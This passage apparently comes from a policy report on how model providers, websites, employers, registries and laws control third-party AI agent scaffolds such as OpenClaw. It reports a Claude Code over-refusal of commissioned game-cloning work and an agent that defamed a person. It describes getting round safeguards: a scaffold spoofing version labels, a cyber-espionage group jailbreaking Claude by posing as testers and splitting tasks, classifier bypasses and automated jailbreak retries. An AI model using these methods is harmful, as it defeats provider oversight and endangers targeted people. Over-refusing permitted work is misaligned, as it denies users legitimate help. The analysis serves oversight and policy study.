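| Lever | What the provider must recognise | What it can stop | Speed | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | A breach of the rules | Open breaches by firms with a reputation to protect | Slow, unless another lever enforces them | Uncertainty about what is allowed |
| Blocking a client | Which program sent a request | One scaffold, until it finds another route | Immediate once recognised | Loss of a tool they rely on |
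| Price and rate limits | How much an account uses | Agents that run constantly | Immediate | Higher bills, even for harmless agents |
| Monitoring and bans | Patterns across many requests | Accounts it has caught | Days, sometimes after the harm | Less privacy; mistaken bans |
| Filters on requests | Dangerous content in an exchange | Known kinds of dangerous request | Seconds, but weeks to build a new filter | Blocked legitimate work |
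| Training the model | Nothing at the time of use | Requests the model itself recognises as harmful | Usually the next model | Needless refusals and questions |
| Identity checks | Who holds the account | Use by people who fail the check | Slow to set up | Paperwork and loss of anonymity |
| Restricted release | Which organisations to trust | Use by everyone else | From the first day | No access to the strongest model |

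### Terms of use and blocked clients

Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* says that subscriptions are for ordinary use of Anthropic's own apps and that other software should normally connect with an API key. Anthropic may let subscribers use certain outside tools, but it reserves the right to charge separately for that use. It prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to its servers. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* adds that developers may not build a Claude login into their own apps or collect users' login tokens, and that the company may enforce these rules without warning.

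These rules mostly determine who pays and who holds the login credentials. A separate usage policy covers harmful uses, but an operator with an API key can still connect Claude to a browser, a wallet and a timer.

To block a particular scaffold, a provider has to recognise its requests, but the labels that identify a request's sender are supplied by the sender. *Anthropic*, OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, explains that some of OpenClaw's requests include a Claude Code version number. If Anthropic rejects that version as too old, OpenClaw retries with the number given in the rejection. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would consider this misrepresentation, but a label that the sender can change is a weak basis for a block.

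OpenClaw can also start the copy of Claude Code installed on the user's computer and pass it work. This is even harder to block because the requests really come from Anthropic's own program. The provider could look for other signs, such as a request every 30 minutes or OpenClaw's characteristic files in the context, but a builder can change those too.

In February 2026, Google took the blunter approach of cutting off subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to the login for Antigravity, its coding tool. Google said it acted because a surge in use was degrading the service for others. Some users hadn't known they were breaking a rule, and Google said it would give them a way to regain access.

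### The subscription change of April 2026

Anthropic carried out the largest test of what a provider can do with prices. Many subscribers to its flat-rate individual plans, which cost between $20 and $200 a month, were using them to run OpenClaw. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw use under these plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations were running at the time, and reports that Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party scaffolds within weeks.

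The stated reason was capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Users could still run OpenClaw on the same Claude models if they bought extra usage or supplied an API key. The change therefore raised the price of running an agent without removing any of its abilities, so an agent that could delete its owner's email on 3 April could still do so on 5 April.

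Part of the extra cost came from how outside scaffolds handle repeated text. A scaffold resends the whole context with every request. A provider can cache the processed form of that text and charge much less to reuse it, but only if the beginning of the context hasn't changed. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026), Anthropic designed its own tools to reuse cached text as much as possible, but many outside tools were bad at this.

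Caching makes it much cheaper to send the same text repeatedly. At the prices OpenClaw lists for the later model Claude Opus 5.5, new input costs $4 per million tokens, writing to the cache costs $5 and reading from it costs $0.20. Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens 50 times. Without a cache, those 5 million tokens cost $20. With a cache, the first request costs $0.50 and the other 49 cost $0.98 together, for a total of about $1.50. Cached copies last five minutes, so an agent that wakes every 30 minutes would need a new copy each time, at the write price.

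Capacity is a believable explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave subscribers a credit worth one month's fee and offered refunds, and that Cherny contributed code that made OpenClaw use the cache better. If Anthropic had wanted to end the use of OpenClaw with Claude, it probably would not have made it cheaper to run.

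### What it cost users, and where they went

Some users reported that their costs rose 10 to 50 times, according to The Next Web. Such figures probably come from the heaviest users. An analyst writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, a self-described demanding user, faced a bill of $25 to $50 a day. Over a 30-day month, that is $750 to $1,500, roughly 4 to 7.5 times the price of the $200 plan.

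The analyst avoided the higher price by using OpenRouter to send his assistant's requests to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, at about a twentieth of the cost. He kept his Claude subscription for serious programming. The assistant had the same memory, tools and access to his personal life as before, but Anthropic could no longer see what it did. A price rise can therefore reduce a provider's ability to monitor agents without reducing the number of agents.

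The Decoder noted that an OpenAI employee hinted at the time that OpenAI would welcome the users Anthropic had turned away. In May, Altman offered OpenAI's new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. It is hard to say how many users left Anthropic, because the evidence is mostly individual stories and angry posts.

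Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed product and then locking out open source. He and an investor, Dave Morin, had tried to talk the company out of the change but only delayed it by a week. Steinberger was not a neutral critic, since he had joined OpenAI in February.

The dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* give Steinberger's complaint some support. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for office work, on 25 February, control from a phone on 17 March and use of the whole computer on 23 March. All three resemble features that had made OpenClaw popular. But Anthropic already offered recurring browser tasks on 24 November 2025, the day Steinberger first published his software, so it can't have copied that idea from him.

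Anthropic sells both the model and an agent that competes with other people's agents, and only its own agent was certain to be included in the flat-rate plan. This raises a worry about competition regardless of who copied whom. If a provider restricts third-party scaffolds for safety reasons, its rivals will have grounds to suspect a commercial motive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is real.

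### What has changed since April

Anthropic has revised its policy several times:

| Date in 2026 | Arrangement for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Plans stop covering OpenClaw; users pay for extra usage or use an API key |
| May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for outside and automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan |
| 15 June | Anthropic pauses the credit; outside apps draw on the plan's ordinary limits for now |
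| 7 October | Max, Ultra and Team plans gain monthly API credits, and the rule for plan logins stays the same |

The May credit would have let subscribers run OpenClaw within their plans again, but at API prices, and unused credit would not have carried over. It would also have applied to scripts that ran Claude Code without a person present. Theo Browne, a programmer and YouTuber quoted by VentureBeat, estimated that users of some outside tools would get 25 times less for their subscriptions. Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start.

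Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* still describes that pause as current, and OpenClaw now tells users that their Claude subscriptions work through Claude Code. Anthropic may treat other connections differently. In July, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reported that Pi, a coding agent that logs in to Claude directly, showed him a warning that Anthropic would bill Pi's usage by the token. The October credits can't be spent in Claude Code or the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, but someone who gives OpenClaw an API key can probably use them.

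Using prices to limit third-party agents worked overnight, but Anthropic had largely abandoned the approach within ten weeks. Prices also depend on how much an agent uses the model, not on how dangerous it is. A scaffold that summarises old documents all day costs far more to run than one that defames a stranger in a single blog post.

Most API customers pay in advance, and requests fail when the money runs out, so a runaway agent eventually stops. This is a modest limit, and an operator can remove it by turning on automatic top-ups.

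### Monitoring and account bans

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had built an attack framework around Claude Code and MCP tools and aimed it at about thirty organisations. It told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the attack into steps that each looked routine. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and published the report in November.

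The provider noticed a pattern that no single request would have revealed, but only after a handful of break-ins had succeeded. This misuse was also relatively easy to detect, because the framework sent large numbers of requests about hacking. An agent that gives away its owner's tokens or wipes its own email setup doesn't produce such a distinctive pattern.

Such investigations are no longer rare. A German malware database attaches 37 case labels to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Bans still have limited effect because a banned operator can open an account under another name, buy access through a reseller or switch to a different model.

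Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, more so with agents than with chatbots. An assistant with access to email puts other people's messages into the model's context, and those people never agreed to the provider's terms. The provider may also share some of what it learns. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it found significant misuse patterns or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data, which protects them but leaves investigators with less to search after an incident.

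### Filters and refusals

A provider can filter a model's answers without recognising the scaffold. A classifier, a smaller AI system, checks each exchange and blocks the model's answer if it looks dangerous. The classifier runs on the provider's side, so the scaffold's builder can't remove it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the strictest filters it had yet applied. The company deliberately set them to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that if a jailbreak slightly succeeded, it would reach only harmless material. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities anyway. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

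When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, handles it instead and the user gets a notice. That works well for someone at a keyboard, but an unattended agent may have nobody to read the notice, and its run continues on a different model from the one its operator tested. OpenClaw sets up a similar fallback for Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find it. A scaffold can change the effort score without any change to the model or the jailbreak. For example, a technique that works once in fifty attempts is tedious for a person to repeat by hand, but a scaffold can retry it automatically.

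A filter can catch only what it was built to detect. The attack on Shambaugh was an unpleasant piece of writing, and Lobstar Wilde's gift was a valid payment to the wrong person, so neither would have contained anything for a cybersecurity classifier to detect.

Training can in principle affect the model's behavior in such cases, because the model keeps its training in every scaffold, including those behind a reseller. A provider can train a model to refuse harmful tasks and to ask before doing something irreversible. But asking helps only if someone answers sensibly, and MJ Rathbun's operator usually told it to respond without asking. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that safety training on chat doesn't always carry over to agent tasks.

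Refusals can also be too broad. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes complaints from programmers in November 2026 that Claude Code had begun to refuse work on recreating existing games, even when a client had commissioned it. One programmer called this a blanket rule against games. The provider couldn't see the commission, just as it can't see whether a security tester has the owner's permission. It therefore has to choose between trusting the user's word and turning away honest customers.

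### Restricted release and identity checks

A provider can also keep its strongest model away from most builders. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day, and the two share an underlying model. Anyone with an ordinary account could put Fable 5 into a scaffold within minutes. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic at first gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

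Three days later, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' findings and barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm. The shut-off took under five hours, the fastest complete one on record in this area. But the error message suggested using Opus 4.8, so an operator could restart an agent by changing the model name.

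Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had checked users' identities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would require many people to hand over documents for a service they now use with an email address. They would also establish only who opened an account. Someone with a stolen API key can still use the account, and a firm's verified account may serve thousands of customers whom the provider has never checked.

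After the shut-off, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept a preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June, the US government cleared Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American organisations, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). A new OpenAI model also had a limited release that day (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

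Restricted access has since become routine. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and those that do general software work cannot get access, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Restricting access is the surest way to keep a model's most dangerous skills out of hobbyists' scaffolds, but approved organisations can still build their own. Physical Superintelligence did so with a non-public Anthropic model when it proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

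### How much control this adds up to

Providers are arguably a strong control point because there are so few of them. Most widely used commercial agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so three companies could apply a filter to most of those agents without knowing who built them. Few others could do that. A scaffold's maintainers can't recall copies that people have already installed, whereas Anthropic withdrew a model from all its customers in one evening.

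Competing providers and open-weight models weaken that position. OpenClaw supports subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI as well as Anthropic. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* shows users how to move their agents to open-weight models, hosted or on their own machines. Other models also have the skill that prompted the June order. In Anthropic's tests, several models weaker than Fable 5, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

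A provider's control therefore depends on how much better its model is at the task. The analyst at Forrester kept Claude for difficult programming, where he thought it was worth the money, and stopped using it for errands. A provider can do a lot about agents that need the best available model, such as those that look for new software vulnerabilities, but much less about agents that read email, post online and make small payments, because many models are good enough for those tasks.

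Many of the problems with OpenClaw were of this everyday kind. Kimi K2.5, the model the analyst switched to, also ran four of the six agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues.

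## Who else can slow the spread of new agent features?

An agent that shops, books tickets or moves money depends on outside services as well as a model, and the owners of those services can block it. Employers can keep agents off work computers, registries can remove the tools that agents install, and legislators can impose duties on the people who build or run agents. Each can stop things that a model provider can't, but none has much control over an agent that runs on a home computer with its owner's logins.

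### Websites that turn agents away

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses and buys things for its user. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September, and users who sent Muse there saw a popup about an unauthorised agent breaking the shop's conditions of use.

According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would access the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' logins. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Both companies could be right about the logins, because a scaffold can store a password and type it into a page without putting it in the model's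 context.

Amazon also has commercial reasons for blocking Meta's Muse assistant. It objects that agents skip the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon has its own feature, Buy for Me, which buys other brands' products on those brands' websites.

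Banks have a stronger safety argument than shops for restricting agents, because a mistaken transfer can do far more harm than a mistaken grocery order. In October, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents move money by using a customer's login and reading the screen. He called this unsafe and said the bank tries to block it, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of an Engadget article. He also warned that customers who hand over their logins may be liable for what the agent does.

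The blocks spread quickly that autumn. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge), summarises reports that the broker Charles Schwab also keeps agents out of customer accounts, that Delta stops them from booking tickets, and that users had run into new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. Yelp allows agents whose makers pay for its data. eBay's rules forbid unauthorised agents from buying on a user's behalf.

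Websites sometimes block agents by accident. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites may mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Muse ran into checks of this kind at Walmart, a Meta partner that says it did not design them to stop AI assistants. A site that blocks agents by accident hasn't weighed their risks, and a routine software update could remove the block.

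### How a site recognises an agent

Page requests don't show whether a person or a model chose the click, so a website's operator has to rely on clues such as the sender's internet address, how the browser identifies itself and the speed of the clicks. Operators can often recognise an agent running in a company's data centre by its address. An agent that controls the browser on its owner's computer is much harder to detect because it uses the owner's address and is already logged in.

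Several groups want agents to identify themselves. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot prove its identity cryptographically to each site it visits, so the site can decide whether to admit it. A companion scheme lets a site that already knows a customer vouch anonymously for that customer's agent on other sites.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json` in which a site lists what agents may do there. It is modelled on `robots.txt`, which lists the pages that search engines should not crawl. A shop could, for instance, allow agents to compare prices but forbid them to check out. According to the paper, many agents will probably comply if sites give them the chance, but others will break the rules. Sites could then concentrate their defences on the agents that break them.

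These schemes would probably reduce the accidental blocks. They would do less about the agents that worry banks, because a signature proves who sent a request, not that the request is wise, and an agent posing as its owner won't sign anything.

### The Perplexity case

Amazon has also gone to court to keep agents out. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an optional AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

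Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Mondaq explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. On 9 March 2026, a district court accepted the comparison and barred Comet's assistant from Amazon. The appeals court suspended that order about a week later, SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

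In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) explains that the August ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the law applies to persons, so the shopper had accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had sent messages on Facebook directly.

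The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had argued for this reading in court, called it the right conclusion both legally and technically (EFF). The judges were also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the assistant would fail to find the best price. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to undo the decision.

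The ruling concerns a preliminary order and only the two hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Amazon can still sue over its terms of service, and its amended complaint of 21 September moves in that direction. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The decision doesn't oblige sites to let agents in, and Amazon blocked Muse ten days after losing its last appeal.

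The judges did not consider OpenClaw, but their reasoning seems to fit it well. OpenClaw also runs on the user's computer, and the model provider only returns tool calls, much as Perplexity returns directions. If a court agreed, neither the provider nor the scaffold's maintainers would have accessed the website. The operator would be answerable for the visit, as Barnum's warning to bank customers also suggests, even though the operator is usually the person least able to test the agent.

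### Employers

An employer controls its staff's computers, accounts and networks, so it can ban a scaffold outright without having to recognise each request, and apparently many do. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and that the use of persistent agents remains limited almost a year after OpenClaw's launch. Lin cites no survey, and OpenClaw has some reason to stress the problem because it is announcing a remedy. But the admission is also awkward for OpenClaw, and it fits the warnings that Chinese state firms gave their staff.

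The remedy is central control, which OpenClaw Enterprise gives an organisation over all its agents. The organisation can keep different teams' agents apart, set detailed permissions, keep records for audits, and swap in a different model, scaffold or sandbox. The software puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work and uses other models to review what agents do. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which develops it with Red Hat and Nvidia. The software is free. As of late September it was suitable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year.

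This would supply much of what individual users lacked in January 2026, especially a record of what an agent did and someone whose job is to read it. It would also lead to more agents with more access. OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its code. One of its employees describes an internal agent that traces a fault, writes a fix, publishes it with video evidence and merges it into the product. With a control panel, a company may allow agents to do work it would never have allowed them to do on an employee's laptop.

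A workplace ban protects the employer's data and customers, but it doesn't stop employees from connecting an agent to a personal email account at home, even if the account contains work messages they have forwarded.

### Registries of tools and skills

Registries mostly look for malware, often after a tool is published, though they could vet every tool before an agent can find it. The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the name they publish under. Under its moderation policy, users should expect little or no further screening. The registry removes malware, spam and illegal content, but leaves up servers that are badly made or have security holes.

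In February 2026, the security firm Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, and found 341 that were malicious, most of which tricked users into installing software that steals passwords. Within days, OpenClaw's maintainers let users report skills, began hiding any that drew several reports, and arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check each skill. ClawHub now blocks skills that the scan finds malicious and rescans the rest because authors can change them. The maintainers warned that a scan can miss a cleverly worded instruction to the model, which need not contain harmful code.

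That response protected people who would otherwise have installed the bad skills. But a registry can't recall copies already on people's computers, and an operator can install a skill from its author's page. Malware scanning also finds tools that deceive their users, whereas many of the incidents in 2026 involved tools that worked as described. A skill that lets an agent trade cryptocurrency without asking would pass a malware scan if it was described accurately.

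### What the law asks of builders and operators

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build from them. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Providers of the most capable models have testing duties, which the EU's code of practice spells out.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 10²⁵. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching Toolformer to use tools took 0.1% of its original training compute. At that rate, teaching the larger model to use tools would take 3 × 10²² operations,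 and the threshold is over 300 times higher. A fine-tuner can therefore teach a model to use tools, or weaken its refusals, with far less compute than the threshold.

A builder who only writes a scaffold uses no training compute, so the rule cannot make them a model provider, however much the scaffold adds to the model's abilities. The scaffold and model together may still count as an AI system, and whoever markets it then has duties that depend on its purpose. Those duties are heavy for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For an ordinary assistant, they are little more than making clear to people that they are dealing with an AI.

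The EU's AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or fall under its transparency rules. Its duties for users of AI systems also do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so the Act does not regulate somebody who runs OpenClaw at home to manage their own email.

American state laws on advanced AI also focus on the largest developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents, and the biggest of them to publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act targets the same group. Few scaffold builders will train a model on that scale, so these laws will not cover most of them.

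Another Californian law, AB 316, does apply to builders and operators. Since January 2026, people sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used have been barred from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law would apply well to somebody like MJ Rathbun's operator, whose main excuse was having given the agent so little guidance. But a victim has to find the operator first, and MJ Rathbun's is anonymous. An older Californian law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but MJ Rathbun was doing neither when it attacked Shambaugh.

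Liability can lead an already careful firm to take more precautions before it releases an agent, but it has much less influence on a hobbyist who has never heard of the law and expects nothing to go wrong.

### Pacing or friction?

Pacing a new feature means holding it back until there is evidence that agents can use it safely, and then letting it spread. The parties described here rarely do this. Amazon wants Meta to respect its decision about whether to take part, Yelp wants payment, and a registry's operators want to keep out malware, but an agent can meet all three demands without becoming any safer.

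They also control different features, and some features need nobody's permission:

| What the agent gains | Who could refuse | What the operator can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, a timer, a command line | Nobody but the operator | No workaround needed |
| Shopping at a particular store | The store | Use a home browser, or shop elsewhere |
| Transfers from a bank account | The bank | Give the agent a cryptocurrency wallet |
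| Access to work email | The employer | Forward messages to a personal account |
| A skill from a marketplace | The marketplace | Install it from the author's page |

Banks come closest to being able to slow the spread of new agent features. They control payments, which are hard to reverse, and they bear some of the losses when payments go wrong. They could open access in stages, for example by first allowing agents to make only small payments to people the customer has paid before. Employers could do something similar with OpenClaw Enterprise by starting with read-only agents and widening their permissions as records of the agents' actions accumulate. But banks and employers could only slow adoption among their own customers or staff.

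The rest can mostly just add friction, which is useful because it gives people time to notice problems. Friction slows wide adoption more than it delays the first builder who tries something new, and it most affects agents that have a company behind them. Amazon could write to Meta about Muse and then block Muse for all its users at once. If someone runs an OpenClaw agent in their home browser, Amazon may not know the agent is there, and the only person it could write to is its own customer.

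## How did earlier platforms lose control of third-party extensions?

Companies struggled to control what outsiders added to their products long before AI agents existed. Facebook let outsiders write apps for its site, Google let them extend its Chrome browser, the npm registry let them publish code for other programmers to reuse, and Apple, reluctantly at first, let them write apps for the iPhone. Facebook, Google and npm each lost control for a time. Apple lost some control to people who bypassed the iPhone's software restrictions, then regained most of it. Each case raises the questions of whether the platform's owner could see what the extensions did, withdraw their access, identify their makers and undo harm already done.

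### Why openness brings both invention and abuse

In his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet*, the American law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls a technology generative if outsiders can use it for things its maker never planned. *How to stop it* (Rule, 2008) quotes his example of the Apple II home computer. Hobbyists and businesses wrote software for it without asking Apple, and when its sales took off, Apple didn't know that VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, was on the market.

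The same openness lets in malware and spam. Zittrain feared that as these got worse, frightened users would choose safer devices that only the maker can change. The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet reviewed* (2008) gives the first iPhone as an example of such a device. Zittrain also saw a middle course, in which the maker accepts outsiders' software but can still refuse it. A critic writing for the Technology Liberation Front accused him of offering a false choice, since people can own an iPhone and still use open networks.

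Both were partly right. Abuse led Facebook, Google and npm to tighten their rules, but none of them excluded outside developers, and Apple became more open.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook opened its site to outside apps on 24 May 2007. More than 65 partners had already built over 85 apps, according to Facebook (2007). By 2012 there were more than 36 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). Facebook settled the case for $5 billion, so no trial tested the complaint's account of how the company supervised its platform.

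From April 2010, a Facebook app could collect data about its user's friends as well as the user, including their photos, locations and work histories. The friends didn't have to install the app or agree to anything, and very few found the setting that prevented this. Facebook generally did not screen app makers, who ticked a box to accept its rules. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody at Facebook checked whether the policy followed the rules.

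Facebook could see how much data third-party apps were taking. In a September 2013 audit, it found that one app had made more than 450 million requests, about 33 times its number of monthly users. But Facebook couldn't see what developers did with the data afterwards.

By then Facebook had decided to end access to friends' data. It announced the change in April 2014 and gave existing apps another year. It also privately let more than two dozen companies keep access longer, a few of them until June 2018. According to the complaint, Facebook considered how much money app makers brought in when it decided whose access to cut.

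Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher with a personality quiz app on Facebook, used the whole extra year. On 6 May 2014, he asked to keep his extended access after the deadline. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it left the app running, according to the British data protection regulator, ICO (2020). A month later, Kogan agreed to sell data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

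According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), Kogan's company paid to have about 270,000 people install the app and take the quiz, which gave him data on tens of millions of their friends. By the end of May 2015, he had passed on data about roughly 30 million Americans. He gathered the data for Cambridge Analytica after Facebook had announced that it would stop this kind of collection.

Facebook learned of the sale from The Guardian in December 2015, nearly 20 months after announcing the tighter rules. It told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete what they had, and both said Kogan had passed on only personality scores. In June 2016, Kogan admitted he had also passed on the underlying data. Cambridge Analytica certified in April 2017 that it had deleted everything, but in March 2018 Facebook (2018) disclosed reports that some of the data still existed. The ICO later found data that seemed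 to come from the two firms in several places, including personal Gmail accounts.

Facebook couldn't count the people affected. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) gave an upper limit of 87 million. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook had no logs from the time, so the company assumed that Kogan's app had queried each user when that user had the most friends.

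The evidence that Facebook lost control of the data is much stronger than the evidence that the data swayed elections. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica mostly used standard, freely available methods, that its predictions were probably considerably less accurate for people outside the data used to build them, and that some of its staff doubted the predictions.

Facebook then investigated other apps. By September 2019 it had reviewed millions and suspended tens of thousands, from about 400 makers, according to Archibong's *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (2019). The number of suspensions is a poor measure of misuse, because Facebook suspended the vast majority of these apps after their makers did not answer emails, according to Global News' *Facebook suspends ‘tens of thousands’ of apps after Cambridge Analytica investigation*. Facebook banned the app of one maker that had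 shared users' data with only limited protections and then refused an audit, but the ban could not recover the data already shared.

Apps now need Facebook's approval to request many kinds of data, and Facebook can withdraw permissions that an app has not used for 90 days. These rules would have made it much harder for Kogan to collect data, but Facebook introduced them about four years after he did.

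### Browser extensions that turned against their users

A browser extension can often read and change the pages a person visits. Chrome updates extensions automatically, so whoever controls an extension can change what it does on every user's computer.

The Great Suspender, a browser extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs, had about two million users when its author sold it to an unknown buyer in June 2020. One user wrote in the forum post *The (not so) Great Suspender, and risks with browser extensions* that the owner shown in Google's store did not appear to have changed. A later version downloaded and ran code from an outside server. After people complained, the new owner released a version that removed the suspicious code but kept all the old permissions, so another update could have brought the code back, as CNCF TAG Security pointed out in *The Great Suspender* (2021).

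According to *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021), about a dozen people had been following the problem for four months before Google forcibly uninstalled the extension on 4 February 2021. Unlike Facebook, Google could remove the extension from people's computers. But users lost their suspended tabs without warning, and the removal did nothing about any data already sent out.

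Google's later extension rules, Manifest V3, do not allow extensions to download and run code from elsewhere, so all of an extension's code has to be in the package that Google checks. Google began accepting extensions written for these rules in January 2021 and had phased out the older kind by 2025. The rules block the method the Great Suspender used, but Google's checks still have to catch any harmful code in the package.

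At Christmas 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of the security firm Cyberhaven into granting permission to publish its Chrome extension, then uploaded a version that stole passwords and login cookies. Koi's *When Chrome extensions turn against us* reports that this version appeared in the store despite Google's checks and reached nearly all of the extension's 400,000 users. Cyberhaven removed it within an hour of detecting it, but by then browsers had been exposed for more than a day. By late January 2025, the attack was known to be part of a campaign covering more than 35 extensions with over 2.6 million users, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The rise of malicious browser extensions in identity attacks* (2025).

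In both cases, the extension deserved users' trust when they chose it. The sale and the stolen login then gave someone else the access that users had granted to the original maker.

### npm and the worm of 2025

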